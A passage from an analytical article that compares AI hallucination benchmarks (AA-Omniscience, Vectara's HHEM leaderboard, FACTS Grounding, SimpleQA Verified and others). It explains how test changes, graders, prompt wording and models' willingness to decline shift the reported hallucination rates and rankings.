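| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | +16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | +33 |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% | +6 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 22% | 22% | 56% | 29% | 0 |
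| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 32% | 32% | 36% | 47% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (maximum) | 40% | 28% | 32% | 46% | +12 |

Google's large models gave fewer wrong answers at each step, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did so by declining more, not by knowing more.

The table shows that GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers than o3, which SimpleQA Verified left unclear. The difference is 5 points, and with 6,000 questions the margin of error is under 2 points, so the improvement is small but real. GPT-5.1 reduced wrong answers much more, but GPT-5.2 reversed most of that reduction. The reasoning setting may explain some of this increase, since GPT-5.2 gave 38% wrong answers at its medium setting and 45% at its highest. Even at medium, though, it gave 6 points more wrong answers than GPT-5.1 did at high, with the same accuracy.

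OpenAI's later models scored much higher. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right on the spring copy for a net score of 20, so it got about 37% wrong. GPT-6 Astra was not in the top three for accuracy in September, when the third-highest accuracy was 65%, so with a net score of 44 it got at most about 21% wrong.

A net score can stay the same while behavior changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about 10 more correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Sonnet 4, but also about 10 more wrong ones. A user who checks every answer would probably prefer Sonnet 4.5, while one who never checks might prefer Sonnet 4.

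### Why version 1.1 lowered most scores

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Removing easy questions lowers a score even if every reply stays the same. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,500 wrong and declines 900. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 35. If the testers remove 1,500 questions that it got right, 2,100 correct answers remain out of 4,500, so accuracy falls to 47% and the net score to 13. Its conditional rate stays at 62.5%, because that rate counts only wrong answers and declined questions.

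The drop is larger for models that rarely decline. The net score can also be written as 100 × [*A*(1 + *H*) − *H*], so at a fixed conditional rate, each lost point of accuracy lowers the net score by 1 + *H* points. This is 1.8 points for a model with a rate of 80% and 1.1 for one with a rate of 10%. Removing easy questions therefore tends to favor cautious models in the ranking.

This explains why most models lost points, but not why Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46 and its accuracy went from 67% to 68%. To get from 6,000 questions to 3,000, Artificial Analysis must have removed at least 2,400 besides the published ones. If Fable 5.1 had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy on the remaining questions would have been only about 41%. So either it had missed many of the removed questions, or the new questions, the corrected questions and the different grader together raised its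 score a lot. Artificial Analysis does not break down the effect of each change.

The new leader's low share of wrong answers is harder to attribute to the change of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%, which imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22% wrong on version 1. Removing easy questions raises the share of wrong answers, so that change would have made the fall look smaller. Corrections to the reference answers could explain part of the fall, but a fall this large is probably mostly real.

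Carbon's lead depends on the size of the penalty. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, so it gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two models would be roughly level. The order of second and third place is less certain because Claude Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points, which is less than the margin of error for comparing two separate scores on 3,000 questions.

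(The entries for both Claude models carry the label "Default Fallback". It apparently means that another model can answer when the named one does not, in which case the scores don't belong to a single model.)

### Where the hallucination rate misleads

As accuracy improves, the conditional rate can rise even while wrong answers become rarer. For example, a model might get 50 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline 20, while its successor gets 65 right, gets 28 wrong and declines 7. The conditional rate then rises from 60% (30 of 50) to 80% (28 of 35), although the net score also rises, from 20 to 37.

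Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro show a similar pattern. On the early-2026 copy, Gemini 3 Pro gives about a quarter fewer wrong answers, but its conditional rate is 91%, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro was released, The Decoder reported that the tendency to answer wrongly instead of admitting uncertainty was unchanged. That was a fair description of the rate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Gemini 3 Pro gave as many wrong answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

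The contrast is greater for Anthropic's leading models. Wrong answers fell from about 31% of all questions for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch to 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, while correct answers rose from 36% to 67%. Yet the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%, so a chart of that rate alone would show hallucination getting much worse. The 73% is calculated from Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 67% and net score of 43, still on version 1 of the index.

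The rate is also hard to compare between models because it covers a different set of questions for each one. The set was 64% of the test for Claude 4.1 Opus and roughly the hardest third for Fable 5.1. A model might be less able to detect that it lacks the answer on those hardest questions than on questions plainly outside its knowledge.

A model can also reach the top of the hallucination table by answering very little. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on both September copies, at 1%. The "1B" in its name indicates about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On the early-2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues, no model with between one and two billion parameters got more than 7% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B was no more accurate, it declined or only partly answered at least nine questions in ten. Its net score would then have been between −1 and +6, possibly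 higher than the 4.8 that put Claude 4.1 Opus at the top of the table in 2025.

Claude 4.5 Haiku was a milder case at launch. Jackson and colleagues reported that it had the lowest hallucination rate (their announcement gives both 26% and 28%), but its accuracy was only 16%. The 26% rate gives a net score of about −6.

In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Argon is a large and capable model, but it is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's 46. From the formula, its accuracy is then at most about 48%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate nearly three times as high, got at least 10 points more right and at most about 3 points more wrong. Carbon's record is better for most purposes, though someone for whom a single wrong answer would be very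 harmful might still choose Argon.

The conditional rate also affects Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is more widely quoted. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the conditional rate counts for 5%. The index does not use the net score. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for the second component. In the example of the two successive models, the newer one would gain 1.5 index points for its higher accuracy and lose 1 for its higher conditional rate, even though it gave fewer wrong answers.

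### Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%

In the early-2026 copy, Jackson and colleagues rank Claude 4.1 Opus first and Claude 4 Opus second for lowest hallucination rate, both at 0%, followed by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 25%. A few months earlier, the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus was 48%.

The rest of the same copy rules out a real improvement. If Claude 4.1 Opus had kept its launch accuracy of 36% and given no wrong answers, its net score of 36 would have led the table, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33, but it is not in the top three. The data behind the accuracy and hallucination charts cover more than 200 other entries but include neither of the two Opus models.

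Claude 4.1 Opus does appear in the breakdown by domain, which runs from the highest net score to the lowest. It is listed between GLM-5, whose score works out at +2, and GPT-5.2, at −1, which is where a model with a score of exactly zero would go. Its launch score of 4.8 would have put it above Grok 4, which has just under 4 on this copy.

Most likely, the scores for both models were missing and the website treated the blanks as zeros. A failed test run could also have produced much the same result. If every request had come back empty, the grader would have recorded every question as not attempted, and accuracy, hallucination rate and net score would all have been zero. The charts might then have left out the two models because their values were zero. The copy includes no explanation, so the exact cause can't be established, but the 0% doesn't belong in a trend line in either case. By the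 time of the spring copy from Jackson and colleagues, both zeros were gone, and the lowest rate was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

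## What do summarization leaderboards show?

Summarization leaderboards test faithfulness by checking whether a model's summary contains only information supported by the source text. The best-known one belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In August 2025, the leading models on this board had hallucination rates of about 1%. Three months later, many leading models had rates above 10% because Vectara had replaced the test.

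### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara asks a model to summarize each article using only the information in that article. A second model, HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 (no support in the article) and 1 (full support). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara trained HHEM only to detect unsupported text, so it is usually called a detector, to distinguish it from a general chatbot given grading instructions.

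The original test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some models refused to summarize some of them, often because a word triggered a content filter. According to the 12 August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company calculated the rates on the 831 documents that every model summarized. A model couldn't improve its rate on that common set by refusing difficult articles.

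On the new test, Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate from only the articles it summarized, and publishes its answer rate next to it. If a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses to summarize 5 of those 10, its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95). Its answer rate is then 95%, which is just high enough for Vectara's published list of the top 25 models. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries.

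### How a new detector changed old scores

The first HHEM, released in November 2023, accepted only 512 tokens. Version 2.0 removed that limit in April 2024, and version 2.1 followed with a new table of results. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* illustrates the improvement with a short passage about the film *Boyhood* that mentions neither a director nor a writer. The summary names Richard Linklater as director, and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. The open version of HHEM-1.0 scored this summary 0.98, almost full support, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26.

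Switching detectors changed the scores of models that had stayed the same. The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, dated 1 November 2023, used the detector HHEM-1.0. Most of the models in that edition also appear in the August 2025 edition.

| Model | HHEM-1.0, Nov 2023 | HHEM-2.1, Aug 2025 | Average summary length, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 words |
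| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 words |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 82.1 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 words |

The average lengths match to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly scored the same stored summaries again. GPT-4 appears to have improved and the smallest Llama model appears to have become twice as bad, although neither model produced new summaries. The gap between their scores grew from 2.6 points to 9.5.

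### Two years of models on the original articles

Within the August 2025 edition, all models have the same articles, prompt and detector, so their rates are comparable.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 84 words |
| GPT-4 | 1.8% | 81 words |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 words |
| o1 | 2.4% | 73 words |
| o3 | 6.8% | 78 words |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1.4% | 96 words |
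| PaLM 2 | 14.1% | 87 words |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.1% | 62 words |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.8% | 62 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 2.6% | 73 words |
| Claude 2 | 17.4% | 88 words |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.1% | 92 words |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 96 words |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 107 words |

Google's and Anthropic's models improved a lot up to 2024 or early 2025, then stopped. OpenAI's general models hardly changed. GPT-5 is only half a point better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is within the margin of error of about 1.2 points for that difference on 831 articles. The o3 model was 4.4 points worse than o1, well outside the margin, similar to the reversal on PersonQA. GPT-5 at its high setting recovered that loss.

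GPT-3.5 Turbo beats Claude Opus 4.1 by more than 2 points on Vectara's original leaderboard, so the test may not measure much that matters in 2025. The articles it used were easy to summarize. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median length was about 217 words and that a quarter had 42 words or fewer, roughly two sentences. A model with a 1% hallucination rate on the 831 articles produces about 8 bad summaries, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Vectara gave this crowding of scores at the top as one reason for replacing the test.

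### The new articles of November 2025

The new set has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields that include law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex. Its example is a passage from a processor's technical manual that explains which pins determine the order in which the device tries to start up. Unlike the old articles, the new ones are not public.

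The prompt changed as well. The old one asked for a concise summary that stuck to the passage and covered its core information. The new one also forbids inference and the use of internal knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the original length, and includes a sentence for the model to use if it declines. The detector probably changed too, since Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* names HHEM-2.3 as the leaderboard's version, while the August 2025 edition names HHEM-2.1.

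Several models have results on both sets, but in its announcement Vectara gives exact figures for only a few and says the rest exceed 10%.

| Model | Original articles, Aug 2025 | New articles, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 update) | above 10% |
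| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Rates from the old and new tests can't be compared directly. The rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose parameters stayed the same, more than quadrupled between the two, so a change of test alone can raise a model's rate that much. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.1% on the old test, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% on the new one, but this doesn't show that Google's best model became twelve times worse. To tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was even somewhat less faithful than its predecessor, we would have to compare the two on the new articles.

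No single correction converts old rates into new ones, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose by 0.4 points, which could be chance, while gpt-oss-120b's rose by at least 7.6. Flash-Lite ranked 44th on the old articles, slightly behind gpt-oss-120b, but ranks first on the new ones, with less than a third of gpt-oss-120b's rate. Vectara found that rates were higher on complex articles and generally rose with article length, so some of the changes in ranking presumably reflect abilities that the old articles didn't test. The new set also gives much more precise rates. The margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro's rate is about 0.8 points, and it would have been 2.3 with 831 articles.

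### DeepSeek R1 and true details the article lacks

In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and Vectara compared it with DeepSeek V3, its predecessor without the reasoning training. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Vectara then scored the same summaries with general language models, using the method of Google's FACTS Grounding test, and repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o.

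| Grader | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 does worse than V3 in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the grader. R1's hallucination rate is nearly four times V3's with HHEM and only about one and a half times V3's with the language models as graders. The language-model gaps are 1.1 to 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error for two separate scores on about 1,000 articles. Those three rows also share graders, so they don't count as three independent confirmations. For o1 and GPT-4o, even the order depends on the grader, and either order could be due to chance. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say that reasoning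 makes models less faithful.

To explain the fourfold difference, Vectara looked at the underlying scores. The typical summary was about equally good, with a median score of 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3. But R1's scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.06. Vectara hypothesizes that R1 writes many more borderline summaries. With a cut-off at 0.5, modest weaknesses in many summaries can produce a large difference in the hallucination rate.

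One likely source of borderline summaries is detail that is true but missing from the article. The people who labeled summaries for *FaithBench* had a separate category for it, "benign", next to "unwanted" for contradictions and unsupported claims and "questionable" for unclear cases. By the counts of Tamber and colleagues, 547 of the 750 summaries in *FaithBench* contain some kind of hallucination, and in 84 of them the label is benign. (Its makers chose articles on which detectors disagreed, so these shares are far higher than in ordinary use.)

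Under Vectara's prompt, a true addition is an error. Such an addition usually does no harm, and may help, when the reader wants to know what a news story is about. It is a serious fault in a summary of a contract or a patient's file, where the reader needs to know what the document contains. A more general problem is that a reader who has only the summary can't tell true additions from false ones. In the *Boyhood* summary, for example, the claim that Linklater directed the film is true, but the claim that Vanessa Taylor wrote it with him is false. So it seems right for a faithfulness test to count both kinds as errors, provided nobody reads the resulting rate as the share of statements that are false.

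A model with more knowledge has more true detail to add, so its summaries could become less faithful while its answers to factual questions improve.

### Do longer summaries fail more often?

HHEM labels each summary as a whole, so longer summaries have more chances to fail. If every sentence had an independent 1% chance of containing something unsupported, 3.9% of four-sentence summaries and 7.7% of eight-sentence summaries would fail.

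Length seems to explain part of Anthropic's poor results on the old articles. Claude Sonnet 4 had a hallucination rate of 4.5% with summaries of 116 words, three times GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% with summaries of 78 words. Dividing each rate by summary length gives 3.9% per 100 words for Claude and 1.9% for GPT-4o, so Claude's rate is still about twice as high. This adjustment is crude, but it is enough to show that length doesn't explain the whole difference.

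Summary length can't explain the DeepSeek result. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's board, R1 has a higher hallucination rate than V3, but its summaries are shorter, averaging 77 words to V3's 88. The May 2025 update of R1 averaged 139 words, nearly twice as many as the original, and its rate was about half as high. GPT-5 also wrote longer summaries at its high setting than at its minimal one, and hallucinated less. Differences between models evidently outweigh length in these cases.

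The new prompt's 20% limit only partly removes the problem, because it still allows a summary of up to 200 words for a 1,000-word article and up to 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. When Vectara finds more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles, the cause could be the difficulty of a long source or the length of the summary. A model can also do well by staying close to the article's wording. Tamber and colleagues point out that a program that copied all or part of the article would technically never hallucinate.

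### How often HHEM agrees with people

Researchers usually test a detector on summaries that people have already labeled. Because most summaries are faithful, a detector that approved everything would look accurate. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries the detector catches and the percentage of faithful ones it passes. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

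Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, on four labeled collections. Its balanced accuracy averaged 66%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o with the best prompt they tried. On *FaithBench* it scored 53%, barely better than guessing, but this is partly by design, because the articles were chosen partly for HHEM's disagreements with other detectors. Tamber and colleagues write that the leaderboard relied on this free version, but the leaderboard's own page names the commercial HHEM-2.1, so the accuracy of the detector actually in use may have been somewhat different.

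In Vectara's own tests, the newer HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth, one of the labeled collections, at every article length, while HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 38%. HHEM-2.3 caught 59% of hallucinations in summaries of shorter council meeting transcripts and 73% in summaries of longer ones. If HHEM-2.3 does score the new leaderboard, its higher detection rate would raise the published hallucination rates even on the old articles.

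A detector that missed the same share of every model's errors would still rank the models correctly. But newer models may make subtler errors, such as a slight shift of meaning or an opinion restated as fact. HHEM would then miss a larger share of their errors, and the measured hallucination rate would fall even if the summaries were no more faithful.

Tamber and colleagues proposed a replacement called FaithJudge, which uses OpenAI's language model o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, as the grader. Along with each summary to grade, the model is given other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. On *FaithBench* this raised balanced accuracy to 84%. The method still misses too many hallucinations, and it flags benign additions almost at random (34 of the 84). It also works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, which makes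 a large new test expensive.

Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in *FaithBench* by human labels and compared that ranking with the one from each automatic method. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6. A random ranking would get 22 or 23 wrong on average. The comparison favors FaithJudge, which used the same articles as the human ranking and was given human labels for them, while the leaderboard used its full set of articles. Even so, getting more than a third of pairs wrong is a poor result for a leaderboard that people use to choose between models.

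Rankings of newer models also change with the grader. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists twelve models, and the two from the Gemini 2.5 family lead at 6.3% and 6.7%. The May 2025 update of R1 is third at 9.8%, ahead of o3-mini at 12.5% and GPT-4o at 15.9%. Under HHEM, the same version of R1 ranked last of the twelve, at 7.7%, and o3-mini ranked first, at 0.8%. FaithJudge's leaderboard also includes question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, so the different tasks may explain part of the reversal.

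### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding uses several graders and is designed to stop models from scoring well by saying little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. About half of the requests are kept private. Some ask for a summary and others for an explanation, a comparison or a rewritten text. Every prompt tells the model to rely on the document alone.

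Grading has two stages. The graders first disqualify any reply that fails to address the request. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model asked about the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power replies only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. Vectara's method would probably pass this reply because it doesn't contradict the document, but FACTS Grounding counts it as inaccurate. The remaining replies count as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. In the original version, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each graded every reply, and their three results were averaged to reduce the effect of any model favoring its own writing.

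Three graders aren't necessarily better than one good one. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three graders on about 400 human-labeled replies. With the prompts chosen for the leaderboard, GPT-4o passed 32% of the replies people had judged inaccurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%. Averaging the graders' scores can cancel out their individual preferences but can't catch errors that all three miss. Tamber and colleagues found that a majority vote of several models did no better on *FaithBench* than o3-mini alone.

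Like Vectara's board, FACTS Grounding has a series break. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports a score of 83.6% for the early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version with improved graders, in which the best of fifteen models scored 74.2%. Scores within this second version can safely be compared with each other.

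| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | −5.2 |
| o3 | 36.2% | GPT-5 | 69.6% | +33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | −19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | +5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | +7.3 |

All five changes exceed their margins of error of 3 to about 4 points. The large gain from o3 to GPT-5 is consistent with HHEM's scores on Vectara's old articles. Other comparisons conflict. For example, GPT-4.1 had less than half the hallucination rate of Claude Sonnet 4 on those articles, but trails it here by more than 10 points.

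Gemini 3 Pro's lower score is better evidence of a real decline than anything on Vectara's two boards, because both Gemini models answered the same requests and had the same graders. The decline is about 5 points, far smaller than a factor of twelve. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor on FACTS Parametric, the trivia test in the same suite, so it did better from memory and worse when answering from a document. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because, if the benchmark's second version still counts disqualified replies as inaccurate, the score could have fallen because of shorter or less complete answers as well as unsupported claims.

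## How much do prompt wording and willingness to answer move the trend?

On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI added three sentences to the prompt for its own run of SimpleQA Verified, the test by Haas and colleagues. When models had received only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the added sentences, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested.

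### What a score measures when every model guesses

Epoch ranks models by accuracy, so declining to answer lowers a model's score as much as answering wrongly. When the prompt contained only the question, Haiku 4.5 declined so often that it could not have scored above 18%. The maximum possible score was 36% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gap between Anthropic's and Google's models could therefore have come from a difference in willingness to answer.

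The same thing can happen between two generations of one company's models. Suppose two successive models would each get 45 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. The older one declines 60, gets 25 right and gets 15 wrong. The newer one declines 10, gets 43 right and gets 47 wrong. An accuracy chart would show a gain of 18 points, and a chart of wrong answers would show hallucination roughly tripling, even though both models know the same amount.

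The new prompt describes the task as "a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. Epoch chose the wording with Generality Labs, which had recommended the change. They tested nine candidate instructions, and the question with no instruction, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. Using many models was sensible, because a sentence that gets one model to guess may have little effect on another. Epoch does not explain how it ranked the nine candidates, which matters because the wording that produces the fewest declined questions may not produce the most correct answers.

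The new score measures how many facts a model can produce when pressed, including some lucky guesses, but no longer measures whether the model recognizes what it doesn't know. When models answer almost everything, the wrong-answer share is about 100% minus accuracy, so a model that would normally have declined looks the same as one that would normally have made something up. A rising line on Epoch's new chart is good evidence that models know more, but weak evidence about how often they invent facts in ordinary use, where most users don't tell a chatbot that they are playing a guessing game.

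### Equal knowledge, unequal declining

Two small open models show how much declining to answer can, by itself, change a hallucination rate. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks random people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database, and asks a model for an overview of each in about 200 words, including three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children. Software then compares the reply with a reference description and labels it as matching, hallucinated or declined.

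| Model | Matching | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal matching rates to mean that the two models have the same breadth of knowledge. A "match" only means that the model described roughly the right thing, but the two also did about equally well on the details, getting about half of the requested facts wrong in their matching replies. The 38.8% rate is a minimum for Llama, which might have matched a few more if it had tried the questions it declined. The labeling software agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. Still, Gemma's hallucination rate is nearly twice Llama's, and almost all of the difference comes from how often each model declined.

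The benchmark's main score gives a model one point out of three for declining to answer. Llama scores 28.9 and Gemma 19.5. Based on the published rates, correct facts contribute about 18 points to Llama's score and 19 to Gemma's, while declining adds about 10 to Llama's and 1 to Gemma's. Llama's lead therefore comes entirely from the credit for declining. A model that declined to answer anything would score about 33, ahead of six of the 25 models tested.

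That credit can also hide a change between generations. GPT-4.1 mini scores 48.1 and GPT-5 mini, released four months later, scores 49.6, but GPT-5 mini declined about half of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini almost none. Between the two models, hallucinated descriptions fell from about 22% of all replies to about 4%, and the points from correct facts fell from about 49 to 33. Robertson and colleagues warn that declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and suggest that a model should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

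### When the wording reverses a ranking

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA makes the clearest case for checking the prompt before comparing generations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then ran it again with an instruction to guess. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They call the newer model GPT-5-mini, its name in the API.)

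| Results and prompt | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Kalai and colleagues, question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older model, o4-mini, leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on the bare question, but GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 when both are told to guess. Both differences are statistically significant, so the instruction to guess turns an apparent loss of knowledge into a small gain. It also raises GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77%, almost as high as o4-mini's.

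Even without a deliberate change of wording, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions in one set of results and 52% in the other. Kalai and colleagues used the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and those settings may explain the difference. A trend in how often models decline to answer may be misleading if different testers measured the rates.

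The same researchers ran four larger models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. One prompt told the model to guess because only correct answers would earn credit. Another offered one point for a correct answer, half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. This rule is equivalent to the net score, since under both a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

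| Model | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, question only | Net score, told the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 7 | 14 |

Telling the models to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 9 points and hardly affected the others. It had trailed GPT-5 by 12 points and now trailed by 4, so about two thirds of the gap came from unwillingness to answer rather than missing knowledge.

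The order of the net scores also changes. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the bare question, but the order of the three reverses when the prompt includes the scoring rule. The gaps between neighboring scores on the bare question could be due to chance, but Grok 4's 8-point lead under the stated rule is well outside the margin of error of about 4 points for two separate scores. GPT-5 and Grok 4 can apparently withhold many of their wrong answers, but only do so when the prompt includes the scoring rule.

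Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues also used rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. All four models had negative scores under both, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues note that they ran the models at default settings and did not match them for cost, so the table is better evidence of the effect of prompts than of which company's model is best.

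An instruction to decline can create a difference between model generations that doesn't appear without it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer, true or false, as a hallucination. Without further instructions, all three models answered every question, for a hallucination rate of 100%. When the prompt told them to decline if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38 questions. A chart of the rate from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o would therefore be flat with the first prompt but fall from 38% to 0% with the second.

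This test measures instruction-following more than knowledge, but instruction-following also affects scores on ordinary leaderboards whose prompts encourage declining. Hintsanen ran a second experiment with 50 questions, 40 of which called for declining. The instruction reduced hallucination from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions that they could have answered from the text. These figures are rough because the experiment had so few questions.

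### Splitting Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain

Because AA-Omniscience's prompt encourages models to decline questions, a newer model can score better by following that advice more closely. In early-2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro (55.3% versus 55.9%) but a much lower conditional hallucination rate (49.9% versus 90.9%).

Since accuracy and the conditional rate together determine the net score, we can change one at a time:

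| Accuracy from | Conditional rate from | Net score | Change from Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.6 | −1.2 |
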